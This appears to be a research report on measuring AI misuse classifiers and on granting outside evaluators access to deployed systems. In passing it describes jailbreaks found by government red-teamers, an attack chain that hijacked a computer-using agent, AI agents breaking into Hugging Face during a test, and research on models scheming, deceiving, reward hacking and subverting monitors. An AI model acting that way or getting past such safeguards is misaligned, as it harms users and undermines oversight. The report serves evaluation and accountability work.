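Most of the scores above are hard to relate to a live service because the test sets contain far too much harmful content. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Poly-Guard*, a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples for 19 guards, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They wrote prompts that break a particular safety rule, then rewrote each one to comply while keeping its topic, so the set is about half harmful by design. This is a sensible way to test whether a guard can tell similar cases apart, but no developer's traffic is half harmful.

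F1 is especially misleading on such a mix. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + wrong flags + missed harm)

The formula leaves out harmless exchanges that the guard correctly lets through, although they make up nearly all of real traffic. On a half-harmful test set, a program that flags everything scores 66.7. On Chua and colleagues' texts, 76.6% of which are harmful, the same program would score 86.7, higher than any system in the table above in any language. Their test exposes missed harm well, as in WildGuard's Tamil score, but it could not show that a guard flagged too many harmless exchanges.

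Precision falls even more when harmful items are rarer. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard maker's own paper, reports one run with 475 false alarms among 3,599 harmless items and 354 misses among 2,756 harmful ones. That gives a recall of 87%, a false-positive rate of 13% and a precision of 83%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 6% if one exchange in 100 were harmful. At one in 100,000, about one flag in 15,000 would be correct, and the guard would flag 13% of all traffic, about 260 times the share that Anthropic reported for its own system.

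*Exstill* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts that sound harmful. gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of them. A guard built by the paper's own team flagged 9.8%, less than half the rate of the larger Qwen3Guard model, although the two were within one point of each other on each of four overall F1 scores. People choosing between those two guards on F1 alone would miss this difference. Open guards would probably flag a smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary traffic, because benchmark designers choose harmless items that look suspicious.

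Test sets are also too small to measure the low error rates that deployed systems need. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 3,599 harmless items would produce about two false alarms, too few to distinguish a good guard from one twice as bad. A better method is to tune every guard to the same low flag rate on a public chat log, as Anthropic did with WildChat, and compare how much harm each one catches. Kang and colleagues avoided measures based on scores because several commercial services don't return scores, and because an open guard's scores may not be true probabilities. The second concern matters less here, because setting a threshold this way only requires scores that rank exchanges in a useful order.

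The mix of safe and unsafe examples also affects training. *TWGuard* (2026) compared two guards for Taiwan, one trained on a natural mix (7.2% unsafe) and the other on a balanced mix. The guard trained on the natural mix had higher precision and fewer false positives, but slightly lower recall. The base rates that matter for biological weapons are far below 7.2%, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

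Many benchmarks also label the prompt alone, while a production safeguard can judge the answer too. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sent 6,000 prompts to seven models. 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 3.7% of the prompt-answer pairs were harmful, mainly because the models usually gave safe answers. Just 18 prompts drew a harmful answer from all seven models. How much a guard has to catch therefore depends on the model it protects, so an outsider who pairs the guard with a different model is testing it on a different task.

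### What carries over

The best evidence on how an open guard compares with a deployed one comes from OpenAI. On its 2022 moderation dataset, the open gpt-oss-safeguard scored slightly higher than the deployed Safety Reasoner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Safety Reasoner was marginally ahead on ToxicChat, a set of questions that people had put to an open chatbot. In a harder internal test, a verdict counted only if it was right under every policy supplied. Maginative reports that the larger open model scored 46.3% on this test and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. A model could score this low and still judge each policy well. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model scoring 46.3% would be right about 93% of the time on each.

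These results suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard is a fair stand-in for Safety Reasoner on ordinary moderation. They don't cover the biology and cybersecurity policies that matter most for severe misuse, and Safety Reasoner is only one component of the deployed system. The fast classifiers that pass biology conversations to it resemble those in OpenAI's Moderation API, so a poor score for the Moderation API doesn't mean the whole system would score poorly.

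None of these studies compares an open guard with a frontier developer's full system, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. One practical difficulty is that API filters can block the test prompts, which is why *CultureGuard* (2025) left GPT-4o out of a guard comparison.

Findings about a safeguard's design can still apply to deployed systems whose weights are unavailable. A researcher can build a fast first stage and a slower second one from open models, then measure how much harm the first stage misses and how long each stage takes. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard for production use that outputs a single token to save time, with a target of finishing nine calls in ten within 100 milliseconds. Guards that reason first take longer. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 27 to 57 milliseconds for its own models, roughly 13 to 16 times faster than GuardReasoner, which writes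 out its reasoning. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. An outsider can't judge whether that much computing was justified without knowing what the faster stage would have missed on live traffic.

Activation probes are a promising case because outsiders can train them on any model whose weights they hold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. The team released its code and synthetic dataset.

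These open guard models make one prediction for a whole sequence and don't smooth their scores, unlike the Anthropic probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic found that its probe did worse when it used fewer of the model's layers. Anyone can test on an open model whether the probe's design choices help in general.

However, probes need a careful baseline. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) rebuilt a monitor trained on 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and 100 harmless ones that it had answered. Such a monitor can score well by predicting whether the model will refuse, which the model's own answer would reveal anyway. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitors the paper tested did no better than the model's behaviour. A probe on a production model could have the same fault, and outsiders can share the test for it with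 developers even if they can't run it themselves.

Deployed systems also seem to make the same types of error as open guards. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found a deployed constitutional classifier blocking a legitimate educational question about biology, much as open guards react to alarming words in harmless sentences. This single case doesn't show how often the error occurs in the deployed system, and the rate on an open guard is a poor guide because the deployed system's developer sets its own threshold for blocking.

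Chakrabarti and colleagues note that platforms rarely release the test sets they use to validate production systems, or the data behind their enforcement thresholds. A researcher can tune an open guard to flag 0.05% of a public chat log, but without a company's live thresholds and traffic, she can't know what it would flag in that company's service. Review teams and account history are even harder to imitate. She could load invented accounts into Coop and Osprey and test a rule that sends repeat offenders to a reviewer, but how many attackers it caught would depend on how she imagined they would behave.

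## What have invited evaluators been allowed to see, and what did they find?

Invited evaluators can test the deployed system, sometimes in a version the developer has opened up for them. Government institutes have used this access to attack the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI has instead asked the private organisations now entering its offices to check how its models behave during training and internal use.

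### Government tests of misuse safeguards

In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute non-public resources and custom configurations of its systems to test their safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes this as joint red-teaming with rapid feedback. The institute reported weaknesses, OpenAI fixed them, and the institute tested again.

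Custom configurations can let evaluators measure how much each safeguard layer contributes, which ordinary researchers cannot do. Suppose that two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, so that 1% of attacks get through. Another system might let through the same 1% with one layer that stops 99% and another that adds nothing. A customer could not tell the two systems apart, but a tester who can switch off one layer at a time would see that the second system depends entirely on one layer, and that an attacker who learns to beat that layer will get past the whole system.

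In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so that it could learn how the system was built. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers could not use them because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

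This tested customers' security rather than safeguards against misuse, but misuse safeguards could fail in the same way. A weakness that looks harmless in one layer may become serious when an attacker combines it with another, so testers need access to the whole system as well as its separate parts.

### GPT-5.5 and the configuration nobody outside could check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK institute rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI still offered a version to the general public and relied on its safeguards to refuse dangerous cyber requests from users it had not vetted.

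The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours of red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute could not properly test that configuration, so it could not confirm that the fix worked.

Both statements can be true. The launch configuration may have blocked every verified jailbreak that testers had found, but a repair can stop a known attack and miss a close variant. Checking for such variants requires skilled people to attack the repaired system again. OpenAI's contractors may have done this, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the result.

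One discovery after six hours is also too small a sample to measure how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, although it proves that the institute found one. If experts find them at random and at a steady rate, the result is compatible with an average of anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours per discovery.

Under the same assumption, testers would have had to attack the final configuration for roughly 180 hours without success to show with 95% confidence that the repair had raised the average to at least 60 hours. Five experts could do that in a working week. A government institute has the resources for this, but it would need a stable configuration and a week before launch.

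Transformer argues that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, and that a company should not make the final decision on releasing such a model. It also acknowledges that the repaired safeguards may have been robust, and that account monitoring and bans added some protection. The article makes a good case for letting the institute finish its tests, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was unsafe.

Even a completed test would have measured only how hard the defences are to break, not their error rates on customers' traffic.

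### What private evaluators agreed to

Much of the private evaluators' work has been about what models can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists outside tests of biological and cyber capabilities, self-improvement and scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Some organisations tested models with and without safety mitigations, and some could read the models' written reasoning.

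OpenAI has also asked outsiders to review its methods instead of running their own tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few organisations could have repeated that work, so over several weeks OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results and asked for recommendations. It then recorded which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A developer could similarly let outsiders check how it calculates a classifier's error rate.

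These evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, although some decline, and says payment doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with evaluators treat results from any unreleased model, version or snapshot as confidential. An evaluator who broke a pre-release version would therefore need permission to publish that result, even after OpenAI released a repaired version. One excerpt also makes the agreement's terms confidential, which could prevent an evaluator from explaining the limits on its work.

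METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed some of the conditions of the test. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version that METR (2026) calls "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. A company can have good security reasons for removing a working attack or a technical secret, but approval by communications staff is harder to defend because their job includes protecting the company's reputation.

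Earlier in the year, METR had tried a broader assessment that covered whole companies instead of individual models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. The monitoring covered the companies' own use of AI, so the assessment was closer to the embedded schemes that followed than to the UK institute's attacks on misuse safeguards.

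### The September pledges and the November agreements

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, developers promised outsiders much closer access. Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to the newsletter thezvi.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators had often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that a company is about to release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk depends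 partly on how well the company monitors the model and responds to warnings.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, as evaluators. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies, so a harsh report could put that business at risk.

OpenAI first published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 22 September). On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal activations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,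 under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement that thezvi reproduces. Some details about access to staff and redaction come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. A dash means these accounts give no specific term.

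| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert alignment or controls | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December | – | – |
| Materials | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, their reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Model internals |
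| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers who can provide context | – | – |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI removes confidential information | OpenAI removes confidential information |
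| Funding | OpenAI provides tools and computing | No fee; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Resources to be agreed | – |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, on released models only | Findings after redaction | Selected findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These terms improve on the earlier ones in some respects. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post in June, whereas Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can also tell readers what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its work, and says this right was essential to its agreement.

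Publication restrictions can keep important evidence from other researchers. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model, so other researchers can't check them. Those results can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report and can act on the findings.

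Apollo's terms also restrict when it can publish what it learns from staff. For example, if an engineer told an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over claims supported only by an employee's word.

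### Do any of them cover production safeguards?

None of the four agreements, as announced, gives assessors the classifiers that screen customers' requests, the logs of those requests, or the records of banned accounts. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Those safeguards are for detecting a model working against its developers' intentions, not customers trying to misuse it.

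Apollo will see the records closest to those a safeguards researcher would want. It will examine monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, but to learn whether models have tried to subvert controls and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR's monitoring records come from a training run rather than from customers' use. Transluce will review tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. Goodfire will study activations, which some production classifiers also use, but its aim is to find and correct problems in training.

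METR's proposed second assessment might come closer. OpenAI says that METR recently stress-tested one or more of its monitors and that the two have agreed in principle on this broader assessment, though they have not yet settled its scope. It could include the production monitor that pauses Astra's unauthorised actions, although that monitor guards against misbehaviour by the model, not by customers.

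This focus follows from the event that prompted the pledges. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and no malicious customer was directing them, so examining more of the customer-facing classifiers would not have addressed that failure. But the first round of embedded assessments will show little about how often those classifiers wrongly interrupt a chemist or how many attackers they miss.

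The pilots could still show how to measure a monitor's performance. If Apollo read a random sample of flags from internal use and reported what share were correct, that would give the monitor's precision, which Anthropic left out of its paper on customer-facing classifiers. METR's search for failures that existing monitors missed could help estimate recall. Neither result would apply to customer traffic, where base rates and behaviour differ, but other assessors could use the same methods there.

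Time will limit what assessors can find even in records they are free to read. If a member of Transluce's team spent eight hours each working day for six weeks reading transcripts, at five minutes each, she would get through about 2,880. For her to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, it would have to occur in about one transcript in 960. Agents' transcripts can take much longer than five minutes to read, and many important failures may be rarer.

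AI tools can read more than people can, but they also make mistakes. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If METR or Transluce uses AI to screen large collections of transcripts, people will need to check a sample of those it doesn't flag as well as those it does.

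### How independent are the assessors?

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can approve members of some assessment teams, choose which employees they interview, and set different terms for each organisation. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support much of this criticism.

Approving the assessors is the easiest of these powers to justify, because Transluce's staff will handle unreleased models. OpenAI says it will screen those staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Choosing the interviewees does more damage, because a company may not select the employees who know about a problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She thought only two of the four organisations would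 really be able to talk to staff.

Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on the approved list, even if the employee approached Apollo first. An employee who wanted to report a problem confidentially would therefore have a strong reason not to contact Apollo. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. That process helps with publication but doesn't give the employee privacy.

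Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Documents prepared for an assessment can show what a monitor was supposed to do, but messages from the time might show that engineers knew it was failing or that someone chose to ignore an alert. thezvi similarly objects that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a model behaves well in every test without learning how the company responds to alerts.

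Commercial ties raise a separate doubt about Goodfire. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that it values its independence. But its assignment is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor. Its work may well make the models safer, but it is less useful as an outside judgment of OpenAI.

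Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. All three had worked closely with the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators, wrote on X that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from, as Boise State Public Radio reports.

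Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni and Korbak had just lost their jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses, but they had seen the arrangements from inside. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

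According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the employees for some form of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may also make the remaining employees more careful about what they tell outsiders such as assessors, especially when they are unsure what they are allowed to share.

Some of the formal controls are tighter too. METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June, while Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure. These controls followed the summer's incidents, but OpenAI may simply have added them because outsiders will see unreleased models and training records.

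OpenAI's main answer to its critics is that standards for embedded evaluations do not yet exist. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns with the rest of the industry. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, since a badly planned assessment could expose dangerous information or produce unreliable findings. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step.

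However, OpenAI did have some guidance. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' operating conditions. In October, METR had published its own proposal for an alignment assessment. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than its October proposal.

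METR's phrase also gives employee-like access a sensible meaning. Few employees need to see everything a company holds, so an assessor studying training would need the access that OpenAI's training researchers have. An assessor studying production safeguards would likewise need the access given to staff who tune the classifiers and review banned accounts, with the same protections for customers' privacy.

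OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Under the plans that thezvi quotes, Transluce would get access to more models, deeper access to the alignment tests, and information on how the results affect release decisions. Those plans don't mention customers' usage data or enforcement records.

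## How could researchers be given access, and does any law require it?

Outside researchers could study a deployed classifier and the traffic it screens without receiving a copy of either. A developer could give them an interface with more functions than customers get, or run their code on its own servers and return only the results. Researchers call such arrangements structured access, which means controlled access to a system or its data, graded by purpose and trust. Most published designs are for testing models and would need some changes to help someone study production safeguards.

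### Interfaces with graded permissions

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the safety literature and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they needed. Every alignment paper they reviewed used a private or open-source model and none used an API, which suggests that ordinary API access was too limited for that work.

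They recommend a "research API" that would let researchers keep using an old model after the company replaced it, see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, fine-tune the model, and compare related models of different sizes. Each project would get only the access it needed, and the most sensitive functions would go only to researchers who had earned the company's trust. A board independent of the company's own research could weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each proposal.

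The most useful of these functions for safeguards research is the stable version. A research API could hold the model, the classifier and its threshold fixed so a second team could repeat a measurement. It could also report which layer had blocked a request, as OpenAI's special interface did for the red-teaming firms that tested Astra. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that someone would still have to decide what counts as research and who belongs in each tier. Those decisions matter a great deal when applicants with contacts at a company seem to get access more easily.

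*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The table shows the parts that concern safeguards. Each level includes everything in the rows above it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the classifiers | What they learn about the safeguards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
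| AL1 | Switch them on and off | Which safeguards exist, their architecture and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | See how they respond to each prompt and answer | As for AL1 | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and test them separately from the model | Thresholds, safety datasets and internal analyses of effectiveness | More than 20 business days |

Even the lowest level of access would include performance measures such as precision and recall. Anthropic left precision on live traffic out of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Government institutes already have part of the second level. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with classifier scores and lists of known vulnerabilities. Evaluators have often had much less than 20 days. For example, outside evaluators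 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

None of the three levels includes customers' logs or enforcement records, so an evaluator with AL3 access could know the exact threshold but would still have to rely on the company's account of how many live flags were correct.

### Opening the logs in tiers

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to the logs through a system modelled on the disclosure of trades in financial markets. The developer of a high-risk application would run a secure interface with three feeds: event logs with privacy protection, traces of what the system did at each step, and records of each model's version, training methods and known limitations. Researchers could combine these to trace a behaviour to the version that produced it. Verified academics would see capped samples, accredited auditors would see more under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators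 would have subpoena-like powers.

The traces would help a safeguards researcher only if they recorded which classifier acted and what it decided. The cap on academics' samples is a bigger problem, because serious misuse is so rare that a small random sample might contain none. Academics would learn more from a sample of the same size that over-represented flagged exchanges and those just below the threshold. If the developer also stated each exchange's probability of being sampled, academics could estimate rates for all traffic.

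Strauss and colleagues compare this system to the reports that US banks must file about suspicious transactions. The law protects banks from civil suits over reports they file in good faith, and they want similar protection for AI companies that share data. However, banks send those reports to a government agency and may not reveal that a report exists. The comparison is therefore a much better argument for giving data to regulators than for giving it to universities.

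### Sending the code to the data

Researchers can also analyse records without receiving them. The nonprofit OpenMined makes software for this, and the best-documented precedent is from social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot at the French video platform Dailymotion. The pilot was part of an initiative by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand.

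Dailymotion put records of how strongly its algorithm recommended each video on a secure server, and gave researchers invented data to practise on. They wrote code to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and sent it to Dailymotion with an explanation. The company reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real records. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the underlying data.

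The pilot worked technically and spared both sides an extensive legal review. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can hold a company to account, because Dailymotion approved the question and the answer was favourable. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment so far, the system's owner could reject any question. If companies reject questions that could embarrass them, the published results will make them look better than they are. The researchers also had to trust that the records were complete, because checks against deleting logs before an audit were still only proposed for later versions of the software.

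When neither side wants to show its material to the other, they can use a secure enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read, and it issues a certificate showing what code it ran. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) reports a small trial by OpenMined with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. The institute supplied questions about biology, Anthropic supplied a model, and the enclave ran only code that both had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours, but the model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public dataset, so neither side's material was secret.

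Google ran a more serious test in August 2026. Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could not see a Gemini model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and the evaluators as Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the certificates for proof that Google could not look inside.

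For a test of production safeguards, the developer would have to put the model in the enclave along with the classifiers, set to their live thresholds, and any rules that depend on an account's history. Otherwise the evaluators would be testing a system that no customer uses. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that involve sensitive data, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

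### Hiding the test from the developer

Enclaves protect evaluators as well as developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for outside access neglect the evaluator's side. They define the problem with sets. Write *P* for what each party wants to keep private and *R* for what it requires from the other, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

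*P_M* ∩ *R_E* ≠ ∅ and *P_E* ∩ *R_M* ≠ ∅

To test a production safeguard, an evaluator may need to know its live threshold, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer, in turn, needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. It can get this most easily by monitoring the evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator wants to keep those private.

A developer that sees an evaluator's prompts can train its classifier to catch those prompts while close variants still get through. A developer that knows only how the test will be scored can also game it. If the evaluator counts caught attacks and ignores false alarms, the developer can lower the classifier's threshold for the week of the test so that it flags more. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the company's cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test from signs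 such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed the emission controls when the test was over. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because evaluators usually work through an account it knows about, on servers it controls.

Keeping evaluators' methods secret from the developer can limit what an audit finds. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows.

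Research on customers' logs is harder to keep secret from the developer, because someone has to check that the researcher's code won't leak people's conversations. If the developer checks the code, it learns exactly what the researcher is measuring. A trusted third party could review the code instead, but developers would have to give up some control.

### A study of wrongful blocks by language

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a weapons classifier wrongly blocks Tamil speakers more often than English speakers, which means comparing its false-positive rates in the two languages. She has reason to suspect a difference, because some open guard models perform much worse in Tamil.

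She needs a month of records showing the language of each exchange, the classifier's version and verdict, and a code that links exchanges from the same account. She does not need names, and for most exchanges she doesn't need the text. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the number of harmless exchanges is very close to the total, which software can count. People have to read only blocked exchanges, to judge which blocks were mistakes:

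wrongful-block rate ≈ blocked exchanges × share of blocks that were wrong / all exchanges

The figures below are invented.

| | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 200,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked exchanges | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| Blocked exchanges that someone reads | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Blocks judged wrong | 1,200 | 1,425 |
| Estimated wrongful blocks | 80,000 | 1,425 |
| Wrongful-block rate | 0.040% | 0.143% |

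The English rate has a 95% interval of about 0.039% to 0.041%, because readers see only a sample of the English blocks. An outsider would have to send the system about 15 million harmless English prompts to match that precision. Access to the records reduces the job to 3,000 readings, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

Reading the exchanges is the most sensitive step. The readers have to know the language and the developer's policy, and they should work in a secure room or on locked-down computers from which they can't copy text. The developer's own reviewers already read flagged exchanges, so using them would expose the conversations to fewer new people, but they would be judging their employer's classifier. To check the reviewers' accuracy, the researcher could mix in exchanges she wrote herself, with answers agreed in advance. This works only if nobody tells the reviewers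 which ones are hers.

In these figures the Tamil rate is about three and a half times the English rate. The classifier may handle Tamil badly, or Tamil speakers may ask more questions about pesticides and medicines. To find out, she would have software sort the exchanges by subject inside the secure system and compare the languages within each subject. She could not learn from the study how many dangerous Tamil requests the classifier missed, because those are among the exchanges that nobody reads.

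Only a table of results would leave the system, but a table can still expose someone. If only one person used the service in a rare language, the row for that language would describe that person. To prevent this, the developer could publish a language's row only when at least 100 accounts using that language had a blocked exchange. This rule would leave out the least-used languages, where the classifier may be least accurate, although combining several months of data would restore some of them. The rule also wouldn't protect a user who deleted her account if the developer published totals from before and after the deletion, because the difference would show how many times the classifier had wrongly blocked her.

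Differential privacy deals with subtraction by adding random noise to each result. Take two sets of records, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data. A method *A* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*:

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives more protection and requires more noise. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale equal to the largest change one person could make to the count, divided by ε.

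If each account can contribute at most ten blocks and ε is 1, the scale is 10, and the published count will fall within 30 of the true one 95% of the time. For the 1,425 wrongful Tamil blocks, that is an error of up to about 2%, which hardly affects the comparison with English. For a language with 20 wrongful blocks, noise of that size would make the count useless. The limit of ten would also leave out some blocks from accounts that are blocked often, such as that of a chemistry teacher whose questions set off the classifier every day.

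Each new table reveals a little more about the same people, and the tables' ε values add up. The researcher and the developer should therefore agree on a total ε and choose the comparisons before the code runs.

### Objections to wider access

These protections address much of the privacy objection, but the readers would still see 3,000 exchanges, most of them innocent, from people who had not volunteered for a study. Studies of bans and appeals would be harder to justify, since reviewers may need an account's whole history to judge a case. It would be reasonable to study error rates first, and bans and appeals only after the method has worked.

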